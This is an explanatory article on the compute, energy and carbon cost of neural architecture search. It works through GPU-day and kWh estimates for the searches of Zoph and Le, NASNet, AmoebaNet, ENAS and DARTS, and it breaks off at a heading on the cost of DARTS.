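# The compute and energy cost of neural architecture search, and why its results are hard to reuse

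## What an architecture search does and how its cost is counted

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks. A program decides how many layers a network has, what operation each layer performs and how the layers connect, which are choices a person makes when building a network by hand. The program proposes designs, scores them on a task and returns the best one it found. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to the late 1980s. It drew wide attention only after a 2016 search by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le that ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks. Researchers have spent much of the time since then looking for methods that need less computation and arguing over how much energy the large searches used. They have also had to ask whether a design that performs best on one dataset performs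 well on another.

### Architecture, weights and accuracy

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog". The architecture is the layout of that arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. An architecture determines how many weights there are and where they are used, but not their values. For example, a layer that connects each of 1,024 inputs to each of 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights.

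Training sets the network's weights. A program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, then repeats this many times. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the network gets right. It is a poor guide to quality, because a big enough network can memorise the examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back to measure validation accuracy, the share the network gets right among examples not used to set its weights. A search tries to maximise validation accuracy. If it picks the best of a thousand networks this way, the chosen network's score will be partly due to chance, so careful researchers also keep a test set that they use only once, at the end.

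White and colleagues write the whole problem as one minimisation inside another:

minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over all a in A, where w\*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

Here A is the set of allowed architectures, a is one of them, and w is its weights. L_train and L_val are the losses, or measured errors, on the training and validation examples. Nearly all the computation comes from the second half of the line. Read literally, it requires a complete training run for each architecture before that architecture can be compared with another.

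Three datasets recur in this literature, and CIFAR-10 is the small one. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has no official validation set, so a search must set aside some of the training images for validation.

The full ImageNet collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, but in architecture papers "ImageNet" usually means the subset used in an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe this subset in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Because it has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image is far larger, researchers often search on CIFAR-10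 and then move the best architecture found to ImageNet.

On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the task is to predict the next word. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), the version used for language modelling has 929,000 training words, 73,000 validation words and 82,000 test words. Its vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words, and the text is all lower case with no punctuation. Merity and colleagues considered this unrealistic as a sample of language and built a larger dataset partly for that reason.

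### The three parts of a search

In their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) split every method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of architectures the program may consider, and it can be huge even when each layer has only a few options. A hypothetical ten-layer network in which each layer can be one of four operations has 4^10 possible designs, a little over a million. White and colleagues report that search spaces commonly contain from a few thousand to more than 10^20 architectures. Many researchers shrink the space by searching only for a cell, a small block of operations, and stacking copies of it to make the full network. Any such restriction brings in human judgement. A space made of sensible, hand-picked parts is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything very new.

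The search strategy decides which candidates to try. Random search draws them at random from the search space. In reinforcement learning, a separate program called a controller proposes a candidate, receives the candidate's validation accuracy as a reward and shifts towards proposals with higher rewards. Evolutionary methods keep a population of networks, copy a good one with a small change, such as an extra layer, and drop an old or weak one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Some papers call a candidate a "child network".

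The search then has to score each candidate. The simplest way is to train it fully and measure its validation accuracy, but Elsken and colleagues put the demand at thousands of GPU-days for searches that train every candidate from scratch. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day.

The three-way split does not fit every method. Some methods score all the candidates with the weights of one large shared network, called a supernet. White and colleagues point out that this ties choosing candidates to scoring them.

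### Number of candidates times cost per candidate

When each candidate gets its own training run, the bill is simple:

search cost = number of candidates × cost of scoring one candidate

Using more machines makes the search finish sooner but doesn't change the total GPU-days. Ten GPUs running for one day and one GPU running for ten days both use ten GPU-days. The formula leaves out the search strategy's own computation, which is usually small, and the final full training of the winning architecture, which papers usually report separately, if at all.

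The only ways to reduce a search's compute are therefore to try fewer candidates or to use less compute to score each one. A narrower search space or a better strategy can reduce the number of candidates, but the search may then never reach the good ones. Researchers have put most of their ingenuity into reducing the compute per candidate. A search can stop a training run early if the first few epochs predict a poor final result. It can start a new candidate from the trained weights of a similar one, which brought some searches down to a few GPU-days. It can also use a proxy task.

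A proxy task is a smaller or shorter version of the real training job that uses fewer epochs, part of the data, smaller images or a thinner network. It underestimates the candidates' scores, which does no harm if it still ranks them correctly. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the real job.

In *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search*, Amigon (2026) trained each CIFAR-10 candidate on 40% of the training images for about 10 epochs and scored it on a separate 10% of the images. To test this proxy, Amigon also trained 15 candidates for 100 epochs. The rank correlation between the short and long runs was 0.721, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 1 means the same order both times. The proxy is therefore informative, but 15 networks is a small sample, and the usual approximation gives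 a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The 15 also came from the path of one search method, so they represent only the region of the search space that method visited.

The same proxy did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes. This left only about 50 images per class in the validation slice. In one of three runs, the search kept adding layers until the network had about 3.1 million weights, compared with roughly 450,000 and 232,000 in the other two. That network had the lowest accuracy of the three. Amigon attributes this to noise in the proxy scores.

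The same experiments show that the two factors in the cost formula are not independent. Random search scored about 770 candidates in 29 minutes, or a little over two seconds each. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly modifies a current network, scored about 800 in 109 minutes, or about eight seconds each. The annealing run favoured bigger networks, which take longer to train. Counting candidates alone would not show the difference in compute between the two searches.

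### From GPU-days to kilowatt-hours

A GPU-day measures time on a machine. To compare searches, researchers also count arithmetic operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals (Our World in Data, 2025). Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a teraflops is a trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, while some papers count it as one, so two correct counts of the same computation can differ by a factor of two.

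Converting machine time into FLOP requires the processor's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that took about 2,500 GPU-days on V100s. At a peak of 125 teraflops and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 2,500 × 125 trillion × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 30% is the main uncertainty, since large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

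Energy takes two more quantities. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and other overheads add half as much again. CO2e, carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, combine them like this:

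energy (kWh) = hours × processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × kg of CO2e per kWh on the local grid

This covers running the machines and leaves out making them.

A hypothetical search trains 1,000 candidates for 2 GPU-hours each, on processors that draw 250 watts on average, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. The search takes 2,000 GPU-hours (about 83 GPU-days) and uses 500 kWh at the processors, or 600 kWh including the data centre's overhead. At the US average of 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh that Patterson and colleagues use, it emits about 257 kg, roughly a fifth of their figure for one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York. Either using a proxy task that cut each run to 12 minutes or trying 100 candidates instead of 1,000 would reduce the total to 60 kWh.

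The formula also reproduces a real case. Patterson and colleagues list a translation model, Transformer (Big), that trained for 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs, each drawing a measured 296 watts. For this run, the formula gives 316 kWh at the US average PUE of 1.59 and 221 kWh at the 1.11 of a Google data centre in Iowa.

### Why GPU-days mislead, and rated against measured power

A 2021 graphics card can do much more work in a day than a 2014 one, so Amigon multiplies GPU-days by the card's peak speed in teraflops. Amigon's search took 0.16 GPU-days (just under four hours) on a consumer card with a peak of about 13 teraflops, which gives about 2.08 teraflops-days. The same calculation gives about 17 for DARTS, a well-known 2018 method that needs relatively little compute, and over 96,000 for Zoph and Le's 800-GPU search, which ran on cards with a peak of about 4.3 teraflops. The 800-GPU search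 used 140,000 times as many GPU-days as Amigon's, but only about 46,000 times as many teraflops-days. Amigon's networks were also less accurate, reaching 85% to 88% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% for DARTS.

Peak speed is a rough correction at best. Multiplying it by running time gives the most arithmetic a card could have done, although Amigon describes the converted figures as a lower bound. How far a run falls below that maximum depends on the network. Marius Hobbhahn's experiments on a single P100 mostly found utilisation between 0.3 and 0.75, but the profiler showed signs of miscounting.

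The Transformer (Big) run used 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP and took 28 processor-days on P100s or about 6.5 on TPU v2 chips, Google's own AI processors. Multiplying these times by each chip's peak speed (19 and 46 teraflops) gives about 530 and 300 teraflops-days, so the corrected figures for the same job still differ by a factor of almost two.

Power has a similar trap. Manufacturers publish a rated figure, the thermal design power, which describes the heat a chip's cooling has to handle. What the chip draws during a particular job can be quite different. Patterson and colleagues measured Google's systems and took OpenAI's measurement for the V100. Their figures also include each processor's share of the memory, fans, network hardware and host computer:

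| Processor | Rated watts (chip) | Measured average watts (system, per processor) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 GPU | 300 | 271–296 |
| V100 GPU | 300 | 330 |
| TPU v2 | 280 | 208–229 |
| TPU v3 | 450 | 245–310 |

Using the rated power in the energy formula would slightly underestimate the V100's energy use and overestimate that of one TPU v3 run by more than 80%. To estimate peak draw, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, a ratio it takes from a newer machine with eight H100 GPUs. Using that estimate as the V100's average power would give 546 watts, about two-thirds more than OpenAI measured.

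## 2016 to 2018: Searches that trained thousands of networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) at Google Brain used one neural network to design others. This small network, the controller, outputs a string of choices that describes another network's layout. The search trains that network, and the controller's reward depends on the trained network's validation accuracy. The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks this way.

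### How the controller learns

The controller is a small recurrent network, with two layers of 35 units, that produces a sequence one item at a time and carries information from each step to the next. The networks it designs for CIFAR-10 consist of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to detect local patterns. For each layer, the controller chooses a filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). At each step it gives every option a probability, samples one option from those probabilities and feeds it into the next step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

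The controller also places skip connections, which carry one layer's output directly to a later layer. For every pair of layers, it computes the probability of a link and then samples whether to include one. With six layers there are 64^6 combinations of filters and 2^15 patterns of links, or about 2 × 10^15 possible strings, and with 15 layers there are about 5 × 10^58. Some strings describe networks that cannot run, so Zoph and Le repair them with fixed rules. For example, a layer with no input receives the original image.

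One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The controller draws a string, and a program builds the network.
2. The network trains for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The program measures accuracy on the other 5,000 training images, takes the best value from the last five epochs and cubes it. This is the reward, R.
4. The controller's weights change so that the choices behind a high reward become more probable.

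Cubing stretches the differences between good networks. Accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.729 and 0.857.

The last step is the difficult one. Training normally works by computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, but no formula links the controller's weights to the accuracy of a network that some other program has trained. Zoph and Le therefore use REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which estimates the right direction from samples. The aim is to maximise J(θ), the average reward over all the strings that a controller with weights θ would draw. The estimate is:

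∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) × Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1); θ) × (R_k − b)

The index k runs over the m networks in a batch, and t runs over the choices in each string. The option drawn at step t is a_t, and P is the probability the controller assigned to it, based on the earlier choices. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the controller's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The log term is therefore the change that would make a past choice more likely, and the reward determines how far the weights move in that direction, or whether they move the opposite way.

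The baseline b, a moving average of earlier networks' accuracies, reduces noise in the controller's updates. Suppose the controller gives even odds to a 3-pixel and a 5-pixel filter, and the rewards would be 0.92 and 0.90. The score that sets the 3-pixel filter's probability moves by half the reward, up if the controller draws that filter and down if it draws the other. Without a baseline, the move is either +0.46 or −0.45. The average, +0.005, correctly favors the 3-pixel filter, but each move is about ninety times larger. Subtracting a baseline of 0.91 from the reward makes the move +0.005 for either draw.

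Subtracting b leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all the options sum to 1. A change in the weights that raises some of them must lower others by the same total, so a constant multiplied by the log term averages out to zero. Real rewards are much noisier than in this example because each one depends on dozens of choices and on randomness in training, and the baseline reduces that noise but doesn't remove it.

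Every update to the controller needs finished training runs. To get enough of them, Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller with eight networks each, training all 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs. The copies shared one set of controller weights and updated it without waiting for each other.

### What the CIFAR-10 search found

The search began with six-layer networks and allowed two more layers after every 1,600 candidates. After 12,800 candidates, Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings, trained it to the end and measured its error on the test images once. They report several versions of the search space:

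| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over filters and skip connections | 15 | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search over strides (how far a filter moves at each step) as well | 20 | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search with two pooling layers, which shrink the image | 39 | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters in each layer | 39 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by hand | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74% |
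| DenseNet-BC, designed by hand | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46% |

The headline 3.65% error depended partly on choices Zoph and Le made by hand. The controller designed a network with 4.47% error, and they then widened every layer, which multiplied the number of weights by five. They had also fixed the positions of the pooling layers and grouped the layers into blocks of three to keep the search manageable.

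The margin over the 3.74% DenseNet is nine images out of 10,000, which is too small to mean much. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) reports an uncertainty almost as large, 0.08 percentage points, for one of its networks on the same test. DenseNet-BC was better than both, although Zoph and Le point out that it saves weights with a type of layer that their network does not use. The search seems to have matched the best human designs of 2016, which nobody had done before by starting from scratch.

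When Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections from the 15-layer network, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. When they instead connected every layer to every other, the error was 5.56%, slightly worse than with the controller's pattern.

### The language search

Zoph and Le ran a separate search on the Penn Treebank. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the small formula that a recurrent network applies at each word to combine that word with its memory of the text so far. The standard hand-designed cell was the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. The controller filled in a tree of operations, choosing at each point whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four simple functions to apply to the result. This space contains about 6 × 10^16 cells, and the search trained 15,000 of them for 35 epochs each.

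The best cell reached a test perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network in Zoph and Le's comparison. Part of that gain came from size, because the new network had 54 million weights and the earlier one had 24 million. At 25 million weights the new cell scored 64.0, so a little over half of the gain remained when the networks were about the same size. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs. Without further tuning, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.5, a gain they called "not huge".

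Zoph and Le ran this search on 400 CPUs at a time but give no total for the compute used. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), which introduced the low-compute search method of the same name, lists the total as 10,000 CPU-days. That figure is clearly rounded, but it would mean 25 days on 400 CPUs, or 16 CPU-hours per candidate.

### 22,400 GPU-days, not GPU-hours

Zoph and Le do not report how long the CIFAR-10 search took either. The usual figure comes from a follow-up they both co-wrote, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a family of image networks called NASNet. A footnote gives the earlier search as 800 K40 GPUs for 28 days, "resulting in 22,400 GPU-hours". But 800 × 28 is 22,400 GPU-days, or 537,600 GPU-hours. The footnote has the same mistake for NASNet's own search, where it lists 500 GPUs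 for 4 days as 2,000 GPU-hours.

The word "hours" must be the mistake, because the main text also gives 28 days and 4 days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which Zoph and Le also co-wrote, puts the NASNet search at 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues correctly list the NASNet search as 2,000 GPU-days.

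Later papers still reported the compute for Zoph and Le's search as 22,400 GPU-hours instead of 22,400 GPU-days, which understates it by a factor of 24. A table in *NSGA-Net* (2018), a paper on a genetic search algorithm, makes this error and also changes the cards from K40s to K80s. *Carbon-Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (Zhao and Guo, 2023) and *CE-NAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeat the wrong figure and credit the search to the NASNet paper. The error is unfortunate in these two papers because they are about cutting the carbon emissions of architecture search and use this search as their main example.

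Sources also differ on the duration. In their survey, White and colleagues report 800 GPUs running for two weeks for both the CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank results, although the Penn Treebank search ran on CPUs. Two weeks would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. The 28-day figure is more credible because it comes from people who ran the search.

Dividing 22,400 GPU-days by 12,800 candidates gives 1.75 GPU-days, or 42 hours, per candidate. This works out to 50 minutes per epoch on 45,000 tiny images, which seems slow, since the later search by Real and colleagues, also on K40s, took about nine minutes per epoch. Some gap is to be expected because the networks were different. Many of the GPUs may also have sat idle at times, or the 28 days may have covered more than one of the searches in the paper. If they covered three searches of 12,800 candidates each, the figure would fall to 14 hours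 per candidate. Neither paper has enough detail to settle this.

Energy needs one more assumption. If every K40 drew 235 watts throughout, the commonly quoted rated power of the card, the search used:

22,400 GPU-days × 24 hours × 235 watts ≈ 126,000 kWh, or 126 MWh

The 126 MWh figure is a rough estimate that covers only the graphics cards. With the PUEs of 1.11 and 1.59 that Patterson and colleagues use, it rises to 140 or 200 MWh. An estimate that starts from 22,400 GPU-hours gives about 5 MWh for the cards. The 126 MWh is over 600 times the energy the processors used to train the Transformer (Big) translation model once.

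*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which uses a language model in the search, reports total costs of $14 to $102 for each of a dozen tasks. Its GPU time comes to about $0.65 an hour. At that price, 537,600 GPU-hours would cost about $350,000, though an hour on a modern card provides far more computation than an hour on a K40.

### NASNet: search for a cell, then stack it

A search that takes this much compute on CIFAR-10 is impractical on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Zoph and colleagues instead searched only for a cell, using CIFAR-10, and then stacked more copies of it for ImageNet.

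This works because a cell's design does not depend on the size of the image or the depth of the network. People fix the overall skeleton, and the controller designs two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. Every copy of a cell has the same layout but its own weights. An engineer adds reduction cells to handle larger images, and normal cells or filters to make the network more accurate.

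Each cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller chooses two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add the results or place them side by side. The 13 available operations, such as pooling and convolutions of various sizes, are all common in hand-designed networks. An architecture has two kinds of cell, so five choices per block make 50 in total. White and colleagues put the size of this space at 10^35, far smaller than the roughly 10^58 of Zoph and Le's space at 15 layers.

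The search trained 20,000 candidates, more than the earlier search, but each took much less compute. Candidates were small stacks of cells that trained for 20 epochs instead of 50. The controller learned with proximal policy optimisation, a successor to REINFORCE that the team found faster and more stable. The search used 2,000 GPU-days in total, or 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate, compared with 42 in the earlier search.

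The team describes the new search as roughly seven times more efficient, which is the ratio of 28 days to 4. In GPU-days the ratio is 11, but the new search ran on faster P100 cards. If a P100 did two to four times the work of a K40 in a day, the new search used about three to six times less computation. It is unclear whether the 2,000 GPU-days include training the best 250 candidates to convergence on CIFAR-10, which the team did after the search to find the winner. If not, at the 1.5 GPU-days that Liu and colleagues needed to train one network of about 3 million weights, this step would add 375 GPU-days on a different card.

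To use the best cell, NASNet-A, on ImageNet, the team kept its layout from CIFAR-10 and trained all the weights from scratch. The largest version reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. The best published hand-designed network reached 81.5%. An unpublished one, SENet, matched NASNet-A's 82.7% but needed 42.3 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. A small version of NASNet-A for phones reached 74.0%, about three points above hand-designed networks that needed a similar amount of computation.

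The team then tested NASNet-A on COCO, a dataset for object detection, in which a system must locate and name each object in a photograph. They placed the network, with its ImageNet weights, inside an existing detection system and retrained the whole system. It scored 43.1% mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding the right objects in the right places, compared with the previous best of 39.1%. Part of the four-point gain came from using larger images. NASNet-A scored 43.1% on images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, but 40.7% at 800 by 800, which is closer to the setting of the previous best.

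The COCO test shows less about architecture transfer than the ImageNet test, because the trained weights were transferred along with the architecture. The ImageNet results also point to a weakness in choosing cells by their CIFAR-10 scores. The team's other two cells, NASNet-B and NASNet-C, came from slightly different search spaces. NASNet-C had the lower error on CIFAR-10 (3.59% against 3.73%), but NASNet-B was more accurate in the small ImageNet networks (72.8% against 72.5%). The gaps are small and the CIFAR-10 networks differed in size, so the reversal may be noise.

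### How close random search came

The controller's added complexity is justified only if it finds better networks than a simpler method such as random search. In Zoph and Le's Penn Treebank search, the controller's best cell was better than random search's, and the average of its top cells was much better. The difference was smaller in the NASNet space, where Zoph and colleagues gave random search the same amount of computation on CIFAR-10. The controller's best candidate was a little over 1 percentage point more accurate after 20 epochs of training, and its top 5 and top 25 were also better on average.

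A one-point difference matters when rival networks differ by a tenth or two of a point, but these scores came from short training runs of small networks. The team describes random search as only slightly worse and takes this as a sign that the search space is well constructed. If people have already filled the space with good parts, a random draw from it is usually decent. White and colleagues note that a random search with k candidates should find an architecture in roughly the top 100/k percent, which is the top 0.005% for 20,000 candidates.

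Some of the credit for NASNet belongs to the people who chose the 13 operations and the skeleton. The search cost does not include their time or the small preliminary searches the team ran to find a good search space.

### AmoebaNet: evolution in the same space

Real and colleagues, also at Google Brain, replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm and kept almost everything else, including the NASNet search space, though with a slightly different set of operations. Their method keeps a population of 100 trained networks, initially random. In each cycle it draws 25 at random and takes the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent's layout with one small change, either rerouting one connection or swapping one operation. It trains the new network from scratch, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

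The new part of the method is removing the oldest network. The standard version removes the worst network in the sample, so a network that scored well by luck can stay for the whole search and produce many descendants. With the age rule, a layout can survive only through copies, and each copy has to train well again. Real and colleagues found that the age rule was usually better in small experiments on ordinary processors. It also helped in an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores. They still describe their explanation of why it helps as speculation.

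"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" includes one of the few fair comparisons of search methods from this period. Its main experiment ran evolution, the NASNet controller and random search five times each, with the same code, 20,000 candidates per run and 25 epochs of training per candidate. Evolution reached half of the final accuracy in about half the time the controller took. By the end, the two had similar accuracy, and both did better than random search. The evolved networks also needed fewer operations per image than the controller's. White and colleagues note that researchers have since mostly moved away from reinforcement learning, partly because of this result.

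The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 test error of 3.34%, against 3.41% for a NASNet-A of about the same size. On ImageNet its accuracy was 82.8%, against 82.7% for a NASNet-A of similar size, a difference of 50 images in 50,000. Making AmoebaNet-A five times bigger, with 469 million weights, raised its accuracy to 83.9%, a record at the time, without any further searching.

Here is how the image searches compare, with the cost per candidate worked out from the totals:

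| Search | Hardware and time | Candidates | Epochs each | GPU-days | GPU-hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 K40s, 28 days | 12,800 | 50 | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 500 P100s, 4 days | 20,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 K40s, about 7 days | 20,000 | 25 | 3,150 | 3.8 |

Liu and colleagues list one search from this period at 225 GPU-days, rather than the thousands that others took. This progressive search starts with simple cells and moves on to more complicated ones. Its network had the same 3.41% error on CIFAR-10 as NASNet-A, with slightly fewer weights.

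The 3,150 GPU-days for AmoebaNet covers one run, but Real and colleagues chose AmoebaNet-A as the best result on validation images from all their evolution experiments. The main comparison alone had five evolution runs, or about 15,750 GPU-days. All fifteen runs in the comparison would total about 47,000 GPU-days if each took a week, more than twice Zoph and Le's total. These figures leave out the earlier tuning, in which the team tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for the controller. Later papers, including *DARTS*, compare their methods with the single-run figure of 3,150 GPU-days.

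## 2018 to 2020: Weight sharing, DARTS and the comparison with random search

The search behind NASNet trained 20,000 networks and discarded each one's weights after measuring its accuracy. Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), by Pham and colleagues, instead keeps one set of weights that all candidates use and update, which cut a cell search to about half a GPU-day. DARTS followed within months. Its search took a few GPU-days and needed no controller. Both methods beat random search in their own papers. From 2019, other groups began to check how much of that margin was real.

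### ENAS: one set of weights for every candidate

ENAS treats the search space as one large graph. Each operation at each position in the graph has its own set of weights, and a candidate is a selection of positions and operations. If two candidates both use a 3×3 convolution at the fourth position, they share its weights, so training one also trains part of the other.

The search alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. First the controller stays fixed while the program goes once through the 45,000 training images in batches of 128. For each batch, the controller samples a new candidate, and the program updates only the weights that candidate uses. Then the weights stay fixed while the controller trains for about 2,000 steps with REINFORCE, the rule that Zoph and Le used. The reward is the candidate's accuracy on a single batch of validation images, so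 scoring a candidate no longer requires a training run. Over the 310 epochs of a search, the program updates the shared weights using roughly 109,000 sampled candidates, each for one batch.

At the end of the search, the controller samples a few architectures, and the program scores each on one validation batch and trains the best one from scratch. On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, the cell search took 11.5 hours, or 0.45 GPU-days. The resulting network had a CIFAR-10 test error of 3.54%, against 3.41% for NASNet-A. With cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, the errors were 2.89% and 2.65%. The NASNet team fully trained its best candidates, and Pham and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to having skipped that step.

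Weight sharing has an obvious weakness because the same weights must work for every candidate architecture. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and that no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that other architectures keep changing. As with a proxy task, the scores only need to put the candidates in the right order. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) tested this on a set of architectures whose true ranking was known. The shared-weight ranking was related to the true one but varied a lot between runs, and its top candidate was typically only 15th to 19th in the true ranking.

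A single ENAS run may therefore not find a good cell. Liu and colleagues ran the search eight times with the published ENAS code and picked the best cell, which had an error of 2.91%. The eight searches took 4 GPU-days in total.

### DARTS: a mixture of operations on every edge

ENAS still needs a controller that learns by trial and error, because the choice between two operations is discrete and has no gradient. DARTS (differentiable architecture search) replaces the choice with a weighted mix of the operations. If an edge is 60% convolution and 40% pooling, ordinary training methods can determine whether 61% convolution would be better.

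A DARTS cell has seven nodes, each of which holds a stack of feature maps (image-shaped arrays of numbers). Two nodes are inputs from the two previous cells, as in NASNet. Four are intermediate nodes, and each receives an edge from every node before it, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. The last node joins the four intermediate nodes into the output. Each of the 14 edges has eight possible operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection, and a "zero" operation that stands for no connection.

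During the search, every edge computes all eight operations and adds the results in proportions set by a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

output(x) = Σ_o [exp(α_o) / Σ_o' exp(α_o')] × o(x)

Here x is the edge's input, o runs over the eight operations, and α_o is the number that sets the share of operation o. With three operations whose α values are 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. All the α values start at zero, so each of the eight operations starts with a share of one eighth. The search learns one set of α values for the normal cell and one for the reduction cell, so it represents the architecture as 14 edges × 8 operations × 2 cells = 224 numbers.

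### The two-level problem and the one-step shortcut

DARTS has to solve the same nested minimisation as any architecture search, except that α replaces the list of discrete designs. The weights w\*(α) are those that full training would give for a particular α.

DARTS splits CIFAR-10's training images in half, using one half to set the weights w and the other to set α. Without this split, the search did worse than random search. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both w and α on all the images, the best cells had errors of 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the version, compared with 3.29% for their random search.

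A full training run after every small change to α would take far too long, so DARTS takes a single training step instead and treats the result as if it were the fully trained network:

∇_α L_val(w\*(α), α) ≈ ∇_α L_val(w', α), where w' = w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

Here ξ is the size of that one step. The search alternates between a small change to α, using the gradient above, and an ordinary training step for w.

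Since w' itself depends on α, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

∇_α L_val(w', α) − ξ ∇²_α,w L_train(w, α) × ∇_w' L_val(w', α)

The left part is the direct effect of changing the blend. The right part accounts for how a different blend would have changed the trained weights. It contains a table of second derivatives with one row for each α and one column for each weight, so the table would have 224 million entries for a network with a million weights.

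DARTS never builds this table. It only needs the table multiplied by one vector, and that product has a simple meaning: how much the gradient ∇_α L_train changes when w moves in the direction of the vector. So the program moves the weights slightly one way, measures the gradient, moves them slightly the other way, measures again and divides the difference by the distance:

[∇_α L_train(w⁺, α) − ∇_α L_train(w⁻, α)] / 2ε, where w± = w ± ε ∇_w' L_val(w', α)

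This finite-difference trick needs only two extra forward and two extra backward passes through the network. The version with both parts is called second-order DARTS. First-order DARTS sets ξ to zero, which drops the right-hand part and assumes the current weights are already the best for the current blend.

Liu and colleagues compare the first-order and one-step methods on a toy problem with one weight w and one architecture parameter α. The losses are L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. The best w always equals α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. The first-order method treats w as fixed, which gives a slope of w − 2, so it stops only at α = w = 2, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. The one-step method stops at α = 2 / (1 + 2ξ). This is exactly right for ξ = 0.5, when one step trains w completely, but not much better than the first-order answer when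 ξ is small. In the real search, ξ equals the learning rate, which starts at 0.025. Liu and colleagues know of no proof that their procedure converges on real networks.

### Reading off the cell

At the end of the search, each edge is still a blend of eight operations, which makes the network far too slow to use as the final one. DARTS therefore keeps only two operations for each intermediate node. These are the ones with the largest shares across all the node's incoming edges, and they must come from different earlier nodes. Each cell ends up with eight operations.

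DARTS leaves the zero operation out of this selection for two reasons. The first is to keep the comparison with other cells fair, since those also have exactly two inputs per node. The second is that zero's share has no clear meaning, because increasing it only shrinks the node's output, and a later rescaling step in the network cancels the effect.

This process can produce about 10^18 pairs of cells. The program discards the weights from the search, builds a larger network from the selected cells and trains it from scratch.

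### What DARTS cost

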